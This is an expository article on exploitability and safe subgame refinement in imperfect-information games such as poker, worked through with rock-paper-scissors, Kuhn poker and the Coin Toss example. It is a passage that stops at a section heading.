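# Exploitability and Safe Strategy Refinement in Game-Playing Agents

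## What makes a game strategy exploitable?

In game theory, exploitability measures how badly a strategy can lose. It compares how much the most damaging opponent wins against the strategy with how much an opponent would win against perfect play. Researchers apply it mainly to two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which whatever one player wins the other loses.

Game-playing programs often work out a strategy in advance and then recompute part of it during play, once they know which part of the game they have reached. In games with hidden information, such as poker, this can make the program easier for a well-chosen opponent to beat overall, even if it plays better in the recomputed part by the measure it uses there. Game theorists have proved that recomputing does no harm under certain conditions. The same ideas are relevant to programs that learn by playing,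 including superhuman Go programs that lose to weak but specialised attackers.

### Best responses and the value of a game

In rock-paper-scissors, let the loser of each round pay the winner 1. A player can always make the same throw, or can use a mixed strategy, which gives each throw a probability. Suppose someone plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An opponent who knows these probabilities, though not the next throw, can work out the average result of each reply:

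- Paper: 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
- Rock: 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- Scissors: 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

Paper is the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against one fixed opposing strategy.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to throw each option a third of the time. The value of the game for a player is their average payoff at equilibrium, which is 0 in this example. A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all have the same value, and an equilibrium strategy earns at least that value on average against any opponent.

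Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, arrives at the same guarantee through a chess example. A player can choose a move that wins a pawn whatever the reply, or one that wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to a single one. A player who prepares for the worst-case opponent takes the pawn. In two-player zero-sum games, the strategies with the best worst-case outcome are exactly the equilibrium strategies.

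Exploitability is the distance from that guarantee. For a strategy σ,

exploitability(σ) = v − u(σ, BR(σ))

where v is the value of the game for the player using σ, BR(σ) is the opponent's best response, and u is what σ earns against it. The rock-heavy strategy earns −0.25 against paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 per round. Throwing each option a third of the time has exploitability 0.

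Poker is slightly more complicated because one seat is better than the other, and in large variants nobody knows the exact value of either. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) have the players alternate seats. The two seat values then cancel, and exploitability is the best responder's winnings averaged over both seats.

### Average winnings and the worst case

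A player who always throws rock breaks even on average against one who throws at random. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, use this pairing to show that two strategies can draw against each other even though only one is exploitable. Always-rock loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to paper, while the random player breaks even on average against any strategy. But the random player also wins nothing on average from always-rock, which a player who always threw paper would beat every time. Equilibrium play, which in this game means throwing at random, limits losses but does not maximise winnings against weak opponents.

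The best measurements of this gap come from poker. Researchers measure winnings and exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/h (also written mbb/g or mb/g). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, and the small blind is half of it. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 1,000 on one hand and 500 on the next, an average of 750 mbb/h, while a strong professional hopes to win at least 50 mbb/h.

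Johanson and colleagues found a way to compute exact best responses in heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and applied it to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, was exploitable for 300 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). Hyperborean.TBR lost to Rockhopper by 1 mbb/h, within the margin of error of 4, but was exploitable for only 141. PULPO was exploitable for 399 and won the event that rewarded total winnings against the field.

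*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) later reported such comparisons using a nearly perfect opponent, Cepheus, which is exploitable for just 0.986 mbb/h. Hyperborean 2008 lost 22.5 mbb/h to Cepheus and Hyperborean 2009 lost 18.9, a difference small enough to be luck. A best responder would have won 267 mbb/h from the 2008 program and 441 from the 2009 program, whose designers had solved a simplified game in separate pieces, with no guarantee about the combined strategy.

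The contrast between match results and exploitability was even greater in no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount they have. The three leading programs of 2016 finished within 24 mbb/h of one another. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested two of those three and two older programs, and found all four exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h, over four times as much as a player who folds every hand.

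That figure is only a lower bound, because computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game, which is not feasible for no-limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling instead used a crude attacker called local best response. It uses the program's action probabilities to infer which cards the program may hold, then picks its own action on the assumption that nobody will bet again. A true best response wins at least as much as this attacker, so a loss by the attacker shows very little about how exploitable the program is. Local best response lost 536 mbb/h to one program against which a full best response, using the same few bet sizes, would have won 90. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that local best response lost over 350 mbb/h to the poker program of that name, which is encouraging but does not give an upper bound on the program's exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020),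 Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues train the attacker instead, which can reveal more exploitability but still gives only an approximation.

Exploitability also does not predict how much a program will lose. Johanson and colleagues thought an adversary was unlikely to win the full amount without already knowing the program's complete strategy.

### A hand with three cards

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn solved a poker game small enough to check by hand. Each player puts one chip in the pot and draws one card from a pack of three, here a jack, a queen and a king. Player one passes or bets one chip. If player one bets, player two either folds and loses one chip, or calls, and the higher card wins two chips. If player one passes, player two can also pass, and the higher card wins one chip. If player two bets instead, player one folds or calls.

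Player two has exactly one equilibrium strategy. Most of it is common sense. Player two always bets or calls with the king, never calls with the jack, and answers a pass with a pass when holding the queen. The other two choices are random. Player two bluffs with the jack one time in three after a pass, and calls with the queen one time in three after a bet. Player one loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both play equilibrium strategies.

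In Kuhn's game, when player two holds the queen and faces a bet, player one may have the jack or the king, and player two cannot tell which. These two positions form an information set, which contains all the positions a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. A strategy must choose each action with the same probability at every position in an information set. The game has 12 information sets.

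The probability of reaching a position, called its reach probability, is the product of the probabilities of all the deals and actions that lead to it. Each deal has probability 1/6. In one of player one's equilibrium strategies, player one always bets the king and bets the jack a third of the time. "Jack against queen, and a bet" then has reach probability 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18, and "king against queen, and a bet" has 1/6 × 1 = 1/6. So when player two holds the queen and faces a bet, player one has the king three times in four. Player two loses one chip by folding, and calling gives the same result on average, ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, so against this strategy it makes no difference how often player two calls with the queen.

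It makes a difference once player one is free to change. The quantity that captures this is the counterfactual best-response value of an information set: what a player who deliberately played to reach it could earn by best responding from there. Chance and the other player behave as before. Only the player's own probability of going there drops out, hence "counterfactual". For an information set I of player i,

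CBV(I) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · v(h) / Σ π₋ᵢ(h)

Both sums run over the positions h in I. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability of reaching h, leaving out the probabilities of player i's choices, and v(h) is what player i earns on average from h by choosing the best action at every later information set. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses this definition. Burch and colleagues leave out the division, which changes the scale but not which action is best.

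Suppose player one holds the jack and bets. Player two is equally likely to hold the queen or the king. With the king, player two calls and player one loses 2 chips. With the queen, player two calls one time in three, so player one loses 2 chips a third of the time and wins 1 otherwise, which averages 0. The value of betting is therefore (−2 + 0)/2 = −1. Repeating this calculation for the other cards gives the table below, in chips. The last column is for a timid player two who follows the equilibrium except for never calling with the queen.

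| Player one's card | After passing | After betting, if the queen calls 1/3 of the time | After betting, if the queen never calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Queen | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 | 1 |

Player one gains nothing by bluffing with the jack against the equilibrium, but saves half a chip by bluffing every time against the timid player two. Betting with the king earns a little less than against the equilibrium, but player one can avoid that loss by passing. With the best choice in each row, player one's average rises from −1/18 to 1/9 of a chip, so the timid strategy is exploitable for 1/6 of a chip per hand, all of it through one information set.

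Kuhn's solution also includes an equilibrium strategy in which player one never bets on the first turn. Against that opponent, the timid player two never faces a bet while holding the queen. It wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, the same as the perfect strategy would, so its results would not reveal the flaw however many hands they played.

### Blueprints and subgames

Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, and Bowling and colleagues needed 900 core-years to solve it. By Schmid's count, the no-limit game used in the computer competition has 6 × 10¹⁶¹, far too many to solve in the same way. Designers of poker programs have therefore built a smaller game that resembles the real one. They treat hands of similar strength as a single hand and allow only a few bet sizes, usually fixed fractions of the pot. An algorithm then approximates an equilibrium of the small game, typically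 through repeated self-play. During a real hand, the program looks up the most similar situation in the small game and plays the strategy computed for it.

Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy a blueprint, meaning the complete strategy an agent has before refining any part of it. A blueprint does not have to come from a simplified game or be a table. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) represents its blueprint with neural networks.

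A blueprint of this kind is coarse, treating two hands in the same group alike even where an expert would play them differently. But after a few bets and cards, most of the game can no longer occur, so the program can compute a strategy for what remains in finer detail. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) credit this step as the main factor in superhuman play at no-limit hold'em and at dark chess, a variant with hidden pieces.

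A subgame is the part of the game that the program computes again. If a subgame contains a position, it also contains every later position and every position that either player cannot tell apart from it. In poker, the bets so far and the face-up cards define a subgame, which includes every private hand the players might hold. The trunk is the part of the game before the subgames. In Kuhn's game, the trunk is the deal and player one's first choice. One subgame starts from the six deals followed by a bet, and another from the six deals followed by a pass. A single deal cannot be a subgame, because when player two holds the queen, they do not know whether player one has the jack or the king.

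A chess program can search forward from the position on the board and ignore the rest of the game. This doesn't work in games with hidden information, because the right strategy in one subgame can depend on the payoffs in another. A player holding the queen should call a bet one time in three because, at that rate, an opponent holding the jack gains no more by betting than by passing, and passing leads to the other subgame.

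Refinement means replacing the blueprint inside a subgame with a newly computed strategy. It is safe if the combined strategy, new in the subgame and unchanged elsewhere, is no more exploitable than the blueprint was. A safe refinement of a bad blueprint can still be bad, as a guessing game from Kubíček and colleagues shows. Player two secretly picks heads or tails. Player one either guesses, earning 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, or forfeits and loses 1. Guessing at random guarantees an average of 1/2. A blueprint that forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads earns −1/2 against an opponent who always picks tails, so it is exploitable for 1. Replacing it with "always guess heads" is safe because the worst result rises to 0, but an opponent who always picks tails still exploits the new strategy for 1/2.

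## How can improving one part make the whole strategy easier to beat?

Chess, checkers and Go are games of perfect information: both players see the whole position. In principle, a program can solve them by working backwards from the end. It marks each final position as a win, loss or draw, then finds the best move one step before the end, two steps before, and so on to the start. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) note in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that this takes time proportional to the size of the game.

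A result found this way is correct no matter how the players reached the position, so a program can store it and look it up. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits much of the strength of Chinook, a world champion checkers program, to a database of exact results for endings with eight pieces. The chess program Deep Blue had a similar database covering endings with five pieces and some with six.

Solving a game in pieces also saves memory. Burch and colleagues note that a program can split a game halfway and handle one piece at a time, which needs storage for roughly the square root of the number of positions. Researchers solved checkers, which has 5 × 10²⁰ positions, in 2007, and *Othello is Solved* (2023) announced a solution to Othello, a larger game. Limit hold'em has 9 × 10¹⁷ positions, fewer than checkers, but nobody had solved it when Burch and colleagues wrote. No known method could solve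 its parts separately and guarantee that the solutions would fit together.

Chess programs that cannot search to the end of the game stop early and estimate the value of each position they reach. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows that this fails with hidden information, even if the values are exact. The paper uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 instead of 1 whenever either player throws scissors. In equilibrium, both players throw rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and each throw then averages 0. A program that looks one move ahead and uses these values has no reason to prefer 40-40-20 to any other mix, although the values are correct only while the opponent keeps to the equilibrium.

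### The Coin Toss game

Brown and Sandholm use a game called Coin Toss to show how the best play in a subgame depends on what the opponent could have earned elsewhere. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player one sees it. Player one can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 on average if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If player one plays instead, the game enters the subgame, where player two guesses how the coin landed. Player one loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. Player two can also forfeit, which gives player one $1 and is never a good idea.

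Suppose player two guesses Heads with probability q and never forfeits. Playing then earns player one an average of 1 − 2q with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. Player two wants both numbers to be low, but lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

The payoffs for selling settle the trade-off. With heads, player one can always sell for $0.50, so player two gains nothing by pushing the value of playing below that. With tails, selling loses $0.50, so player two benefits from pushing the value of playing all the way down to −$0.50. Guessing Heads a quarter of the time and Tails three quarters of the time does exactly this. Player one then averages 0, which is the value of the game, since always selling also averages 0. For any other q, the exploitability is the distance between q and 1/4. (A later passage in Brown and Sandholm's paper gives the odds the wrong way round, with Heads three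 quarters of the time. That strategy is exploitable for $0.50.)

Now suppose that player two has a blueprint that guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. Player one's average from playing is:

- With heads: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 0
- With tails: ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0.50

The best response is to sell heads for $0.50 and play with tails for $0.50, so the blueprint is exploitable for $0.50 per toss.

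To refine the guess, a program needs the probability that the coin is heads given that player one has decided to play. The simplest approach is to calculate it from the blueprint's strategy for player one, which in this example plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The reach probabilities are ½ × ¾ = 3/8 for heads and ½ × ½ = 1/4 for tails, so the coin is heads with probability (3/8) / (3/8 + 1/4) = 0.6. This method, called unsafe refinement, assumes that the opponent reached the subgame by playing the blueprint, and it gives no guarantee about the whole strategy.

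If the coin is heads 60% of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time. This wins an average of $0.60 − $0.40 = $0.20 per guess, whereas the blueprint loses $0.20. But player one can respond by selling every coin that lands heads and playing only with tails. That earns $0.50 half the time and $1 the other half, an average of $0.75. Refinement has raised exploitability from $0.50 to $0.75.

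| Player two's strategy | Player two's average per guess, if 60% of coins are heads | Player one's best result with heads | Player one's best result with tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | −0.20 | 0.50 (sell) | 0.50 (play) | 0.50 |
| Always Heads | 0.20 | 0.50 (sell) | 1.00 (play) | 0.75 |
| Always Tails | −0.20 | 1.00 (play) | −0.50 (sell) | 0.25 |
| Heads 1/4, Tails 3/4 | −0.10 | 0.50 (either) | −0.50 (either) | 0 |

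The gain is real against an opponent who follows the blueprint. Over the whole game, including the tosses that end in a sale, player two goes from losing about 6 cents per toss to winning about 19. A test against that opponent would show a clear improvement, but it would also rank "always Heads" above the unexploitable strategy.

If the payoffs for selling are swapped, so that selling loses $0.50 with heads and earns $0.50 with tails, the subgame stays the same, but player two's best strategy is now to guess Heads three quarters of the time. With the same blueprint, unsafe refinement still returns "always Heads" because it ignores the payoffs for selling. Here the refinement does no harm, since the blueprint and the refined strategy are both exploitable for $0.25. A program that considers only the subgame and the blueprint's probabilities cannot distinguish this harmless case from the harmful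 one.

### Starting from an exact equilibrium

The Coin Toss blueprint is poor, but the problem can also occur with a perfect one. Burch and colleagues show this with ordinary rock-paper-scissors, in which player one chooses in secret and player two then replies. Player one's choice is the trunk, and player two's reply is the subgame. The blueprint is the exact equilibrium, so both players play each option a third of the time.

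Every reply to a uniform opponent averages 0, so a program that solves the subgame again can return any reply, including "always rock". Player one's rock, paper and scissors were each worth 0 under the blueprint, but against "always rock" they are worth 0, 1 and −1. The average is still 0, so the subgame looks no worse than before. But player one can now win 1 per round by always throwing paper.

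Ganzfried and Sandholm use the same game to rule out some other explanations for the failure. Many games have several equilibria, and a program might choose one for the trunk and a different one for the subgame. It might also solve several subgames in ways that do not balance one another. Neither can happen here, because rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium and, when split this way, only one subgame. Approximation error cannot be the cause either, since the program has solved both parts exactly.

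The same thing can happen in Kuhn's three-card poker. If player one bluffs at the equilibrium rate, player two does equally well by calling or folding with the queen, so a program that solves the subgame after a bet could return a strategy that never calls with the queen.

Breaking ties more carefully would not be enough. Suppose the blueprint has player one throw rock 34% of the time, and paper and scissors 33% each. Paper is now the only best reply, and it gains an average of 0.01 per round. Unsafe refinement would replace player two's unbeatable random strategy with "always paper", which loses 1 per round if player one always throws scissors. Schmid notes that, in general, a small change in the assumed probabilities has only a small effect on the value of the subgame but can completely change the best strategy.

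Kubicek and colleagues give an example in which no assumption about the opponent is enough to determine the right strategy. Player two secretly chooses heads or tails, and player one tries to match the choice, earning 1 for matching heads, 2 for matching tails and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two thirds of the time. Player one's best reply is to always choose heads if they believe player two chooses heads more often than that, and to always choose tails if they believe it is less often. At exactly two thirds, every reply is equally good. Player one needs the two-thirds mix to guard against an opponent who adapts, which a calculation with a fixed opponent doesn't account for.

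### The opponent can change how they arrive

These failures have a common cause. Unsafe refinement treats the opponent's past behaviour as fixed, although the opponent can change it.

Refining a subgame can make the whole strategy easier to beat even though the opponent has already acted. Exploitability measures a strategy over every possible hand, and the program will do the same calculation each time it reaches that subgame. An opponent who knows this can choose their earlier actions to take advantage of it. *Game of Thought* (2026), which applies subgame solving to information-seeking by language models, says the new strategy entices the opponent to change their action. In Coin Toss, player one stops choosing to play when the coin lands heads, but player two still sees only that player one has chosen to play. Kubíček and colleagues point out that the game looks exactly the same when the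 opponent has followed a different strategy.

Schmid explains that a chess position has one value for the opponent, so lowering it can only help, whereas a poker subgame has a separate value for each hand the opponent might hold. A new strategy may lower some of these values and raise others. Suppose one strategy gives the opponent 1 with the first hand and −1 with the second, while another gives −1 and 2. Which strategy is better depends on how much weight each hand gets.

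Unsafe refinement takes the weights from the blueprint and minimises the weighted average. In Coin Toss, if player two never forfeits, player one's average from playing is

0.6 × (1 − 2q) + 0.4 × (2q − 1) = 0.2 × (1 − 2q),

which is lowest when q = 1, or "always Heads". The 0.6 and 0.4 depend on how often player one chooses to play with each side of the coin. Once the value with tails has risen to 1, player one can shift all the weight there.

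Schmid notes that a fixed assumption does no harm if the opponent made no decisions before the subgame, or has only one possible hand when it begins. If player one could not sell the coin, it would be heads half the time by chance alone. Player two would then lose nothing by playing "Always Heads", because player one could not respond by playing only with tails.

Researchers knew of this difficulty before they began refining poker strategies during play. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) credits Frank and Basin with identifying it in 1998, under the name "non-locality". It can arise whenever someone applies an algorithm designed for perfect-information games to a game with hidden information.

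### Early poker programs

In 1948, Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote a chess program that searched ahead from the current position, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025). Kubíček and colleagues date the start of real-time subgame solving in hidden-information games to 2006, when Gilpin and Sandholm built GS1 for limit hold'em. GS1 computed a strategy for the first two of the four betting rounds in advance, unrealistically assuming that nobody would bet later. It then solved the last two rounds during play.

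Gilpin and Sandholm (2007), in *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games*, describe its successor in more detail. They spent six days computing a strategy for the first three rounds, but used it only for the first two. At the start of the third round, the program used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to work out how likely each player was to hold each hand, given the betting so far and the precomputed strategies. It then solved a simplified version of the remaining rounds, usually in under a minute. These probabilities have the same flaw as the 0.6 in Coin Toss, because they are right only if the opponent has been playing the precomputed strategy.

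Ganzfried and Sandholm extended the approach to the final round of no-limit hold'em, where it also avoids errors from treating the opponent's bet as one of the few sizes in the blueprint. Suppose the pot is 5,000, each player has 17,500 left, and the blueprint includes bets of 5,000 and 17,500. If the opponent bets 10,000, the program may treat the bet as 5,000. After calling, it would act as though the pot were 15,000 instead of 25,000. Solving the final round again lets the program start from the correct amounts and group hands according to what the opponent is likely to hold after the betting so far.

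The refined program did significantly better against the strongest programs from the 2013 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Those results measure winnings against particular opponents, not exploitability. Ganzfried and Sandholm had no general guarantee for the method, and the same paper contains their rock-paper-scissors proof.

They also proved that unsafe refinement does little damage if the opponent can punish a bad strategy by changing only what they do after the subgame begins. More precisely, if every strategy exploitable for more than ε in the whole game is also exploitable for more than δ inside the subgame, with the trunk strategy fixed, then any refinement exploitable for at most δ in the subgame is exploitable for at most ε overall.

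Rock-paper-scissors fails this test because player one has no moves left in the subgame. "Always rock" has an exploitability of 0 in the subgame but 1 in the whole game. Coin Toss fails for the same reason. In poker, the opponent can usually still bet, call or fold, so a serious mistake is more likely to show up inside the subgame. This may help explain why unsafe refinement often works well in poker, although Brown and Sandholm found one case in which it made a strategy far more exploitable. The test is also hard to apply in a large game, because a designer would have to know how exploitable each possible refinement was in the whole game.

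## When is a local refinement guaranteed to be safe?

Unsafe refinement fails because the opponent can enter the subgame more often with hands that the new strategy has made more valuable. Burch and colleagues found a way to prevent this without predicting how the opponent will play. Their program looks for a subgame strategy that does not let the opponent earn more with any hand than it could against the original strategy.

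### The safety condition

For every information set in which the opponent might enter the subgame, the program first computes the counterfactual best-response value (CBV) against the blueprint, which is what the opponent could earn by deliberately going there. Burch and colleagues proved that refinement is safe if

CBV_new(I) ≤ CBV_blueprint(I) for every opponent information set I at the entry.

In Coin Toss, player two refines a guess about a coin that player one has seen and decided not to sell. Suppose player two guesses Heads with probability a, guesses Tails with probability b and otherwise forfeits. Playing then earns player one 1 − 2a if the coin landed heads and 1 − 2b if it landed tails. Against the blueprint, these values are 0 and 0.50. The condition is therefore

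1 − 2a ≤ 0 and 1 − 2b ≤ 0.50.

In other words, player two must guess Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter of the time. The blueprint meets both minimums exactly and wastes the remaining quarter by forfeiting. Player two can safely replace those forfeits with either guess. Unsafe refinement returns "always Heads", which fails because it never guesses Tails.

The proof works backwards from the entry to the subgame to the start of the game. We assume the opponent's values have not risen at the entry. The program plays as before in parts of the game that cannot lead to the subgame, so the opponent's values there are the same.

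At an opponent's decision one step earlier, the value of each action is a weighted average of the values of whatever can follow it. The weights come from chance and from the program's own strategy in the trunk, and neither has changed. None of the values being averaged has risen, so the best action is worth no more than before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the start of the game. There, the counterfactual best-response value is what a best responder wins from the whole game, so exploitability has not risen.

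Coin Toss needs only one of these steps. With heads, player one can sell for 0.50 or play for at most 0. With tails, player one can sell for −0.50 or play for at most 0.50. The average of the two best results is therefore at most 0.50, which was the blueprint's exploitability.

The proof uses the opponent's best action at every step, so it covers any strategy the opponent might have used to reach the subgame. It also applies to several subgames at once, so a program can refine each one separately as long as the opponent's value does not rise at any entry.

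The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. In Coin Toss, player two's equilibrium strategy is to guess Heads a quarter of the time. This raises the value of playing with heads from 0 to 0.50, which violates the condition, but the strategy is not exploitable.

### The resolving gadget

Burch and colleagues built the condition into a slightly larger game, so that an ordinary equilibrium-finding algorithm can find a strategy that meets it. This is the resolving gadget. Like other gadget games, it is a subgame with added opening choices that let the opponent pick how they arrived. It works as follows:

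1. Chance picks one of the positions at the start of the subgame. The probability of each is proportional to the probability of reaching it through chance and the program's own actions, leaving out the opponent's actions.
2. The opponent sees what they would normally know at that point, such as their own cards, and either enters the subgame or opts out.
3. An opponent who opts out receives their counterfactual best-response value against the blueprint, and the gadget game ends.
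4. An opponent who enters plays the subgame under the usual rules.

The program finds an equilibrium of this game and uses its own part of it in the real subgame. It discards the opponent's part.

In Coin Toss, player two has not acted before the guess, so the gadget starts with heads and tails equally likely. Unsafe refinement instead used the odds it took from the blueprint, 60% heads and 40% tails. In the gadget, player one can opt out and receive 0 with heads or 0.50 with tails.

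Player one can always opt out, which guarantees an average of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.25. Player two can hold player one to 0.25 by following the blueprint, because entering is then worth no more than opting out. The value of the gadget game is therefore 0.25, and any equilibrium strategy for player two must hold player one to that value. "Always Heads" fails to do so because player one would opt out with heads for 0 and enter with tails for 1, an average of 0.50.

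In general, if the opponent could earn more than the blueprint value against a strategy at some information set, the opponent could enter there, opt out everywhere else and beat the value of the gadget game. The opponent cannot do that against an equilibrium strategy, so an equilibrium strategy meets the safety condition.

The gadget leaves out the opponent's actions because the blueprint might never have the opponent enter with a particular hand. If that hand had a probability of zero, the program could ignore it, and a real opponent could exploit this. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, any distribution over the opponent's information sets is valid if each has some chance of occurring, so the odds between them do not otherwise affect safety. But when an information set contains several positions, the program needs the right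 odds between those positions, because they determine what the opponent can expect to earn.

The blueprint is always a valid solution to the gadget, so in Coin Toss the program could solve the gadget perfectly and still forfeit a quarter of the time. Brown and Sandholm explain that the gadget was originally meant to save storage, and recovering the blueprint is good enough for that. A program can keep only the opponent's values at the entry to each subgame, delete the strategy inside and compute a replacement when needed. Burch and colleagues estimated that they could solve limit hold'em this way in less than 16 GB of memory, although it would still have taken too long. Storing a complete strategy would take over 200 TB.

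Sometimes the blueprint is the only strategy that meets the safety condition. Kubíček and colleagues give an example in which the opponent secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors, and the program's blueprint is to reply with rock every time. Rock, paper and scissors are then worth 0, 1 and −1 to the opponent. To meet the safety condition, the program must keep the value of scissors at −1, and only "always rock" does that. Refinement is safe here but changes nothing, so the opponent can still win every round by playing paper.

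### Maximising the margin

The simplest way to look for an improvement is to lower the opponent's values as far as possible instead of merely keeping them from rising. Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, define the margin as the amount by which a refinement lowers the opponent's counterfactual best-response value at one entry to the subgame:

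M(I) = CBV_blueprint(I) − CBV_new(I)

A refinement meets the safety condition if no margin is negative. Max-margin solving maximizes the smallest margin.

In Coin Toss, the margins are 2a − 1 with heads and 2b − 0.50 with tails. Forfeiting adds to neither, so player two should always guess, which makes b equal to 1 − a and the second margin 1.50 − 2a. Guessing Heads more often raises the first margin and lowers the second. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal:

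2a − 1 = 1.50 − 2a, so a = 5/8.

Both margins are then 0.25. Playing is worth −0.25 with heads and 0.25 with tails, so player one's best response is to sell with heads for 0.50 and play with tails for 0.25. Player one then averages 0.375, compared with 0.50 against the blueprint.

A program can find this strategy with an ordinary algorithm by using a different gadget. The opponent chooses which information set to enter from, and chance then picks a position within it. The opponent cannot opt out. Instead, the program subtracts the blueprint value for that information set from all the opponent's payoffs. The opponent will choose the entry with the smallest margin, so the program does best by maximizing that margin. Kubíček and colleagues prove that every solution to this gadget also solves the resolving gadget.

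A positive margin at an information set reduces exploitability only if a best responder still enters the subgame there. Brown and Sandholm prove that exploitability then falls by at least the margin multiplied by the probability that chance and the program's own actions lead to that information set. With the 5/8 strategy, player one still plays with tails, which comes up half the time. The reduction is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125, which is the difference between 0.50 and 0.375. The margin with heads doesn't reduce exploitability because player one sells those coins.

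This also shows how max-margin solving can miss a better strategy. Guessing Heads and Tails with equal probability meets the safety condition too, and is exploitable for only 0.25. But its margin with heads is 0, so max-margin solving instead selects a strategy that performs better against a choice player one would never make.

### Gifts

Against the Coin Toss blueprint, playing with heads is a mistake because player one earns 0 on average but could have sold the coin for 0.50. Brown and Sandholm call the value an opponent gives up this way a gift. Player two can safely let the value of playing with heads rise from 0 to 0.50, because player one could have had 0.50 anyway. Player two can therefore guess Tails more often, which lowers the value of playing with tails.

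Brown and Sandholm's method, reach subgame solving, adds gifts to the margins. For an action a′ that the opponent took at an earlier information set I′, the gift is

g(I′, a′) = CBV(I′) − CBV(I′, a′),

where CBV(I′) is the value of the opponent's best action there and CBV(I′, a′) is the value of the action they took, both against the blueprint. The reach margin is the ordinary margin plus the gifts from all the opponent's decisions on the way to the subgame:

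M_reach(I) = M(I) + Σ g(I′, a′)

Assume that selling the coin ends the game. With heads, the gift is 0.50 − 0 = 0.50. With tails, playing was already the best choice, so there is no gift. If player two never forfeits, the reach margins are:

- With heads: (2a − 1) + 0.50 = 2a − 0.50
- With tails: 1.50 − 2a

They are equal when a = 1/2, so player two now guesses Heads and Tails equally often. Playing is then worth 0 whichever side the coin lands on. Player one's best response is to sell with heads for 0.50 and play with tails for 0, which averages 0.25. The reach margin with tails is 0.50 and tails comes up half the time, so Brown and Sandholm's result predicts a reduction of 0.25, which matches the actual fall in exploitability from 0.50 to 0.25.

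The table compares some of player two's options. Without gifts, the value of playing is limited to 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails. With gifts, the limit is 0.50 for both.

| Player two's strategy | Value of playing with heads | Value of playing with tails | Within the limits without gifts? | Within the limits with gifts? | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
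| Always Heads (unsafe refinement) | −1 | 1 | No | No | 0.75 |
| Heads 5/8 (max-margin) | −0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes | 0.375 |
| Heads 1/2 (max-margin with gifts) | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| Heads 1/4 (equilibrium) | 0.50 | −0.50 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Always Tails | 1 | −1 | No | No | 0.25 |

Allowing for gifts brings the equilibrium strategy within the limits, but maximising the smallest margin does not select it, because its reach margin is 0 with heads and 1 with tails, while guessing equally often gives 0.50 for both. By guessing equally often, player two gives up margin with tails to lower the value of playing with heads below 0.50, even though player one would sell those coins anyway.

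The size of a gift can be uncertain. Suppose selling the coin leads to another subgame, which the program would also refine if it got there, and that refinement cuts the value of selling heads from 0.50 to 0.25. If player two has already let the value of playing with heads rise to 0.50, player one can play instead and still earn 0.50. The whole strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, but the improvement in the other subgame doesn't reduce what player one can earn with heads.

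To avoid this, Brown and Sandholm use a lower bound on the gift. They compare the opponent's action only with alternatives that end the game immediately, such as folding in poker, because later refinements cannot change the value of those alternatives. This gives the stronger guarantee that a positive reach margin at an entry the best responder still uses reduces exploitability even after the program has refined the other subgames.

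The lower bound can also be too cautious. Against the "always rock" blueprint, the opponent's best throw is paper, worth 1, so choosing rock gives up 1 and choosing scissors gives up 2. If the program counts these gifts in full, the limit for each throw becomes 1. Max-margin solving then finds the perfect strategy, throwing at random, which makes each throw worth 0 to the opponent. But none of the opponent's throws ends the game before the program replies, so the lower bound on every gift is 0 and the program keeps "always rock".

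### Sharing a gift between subgames

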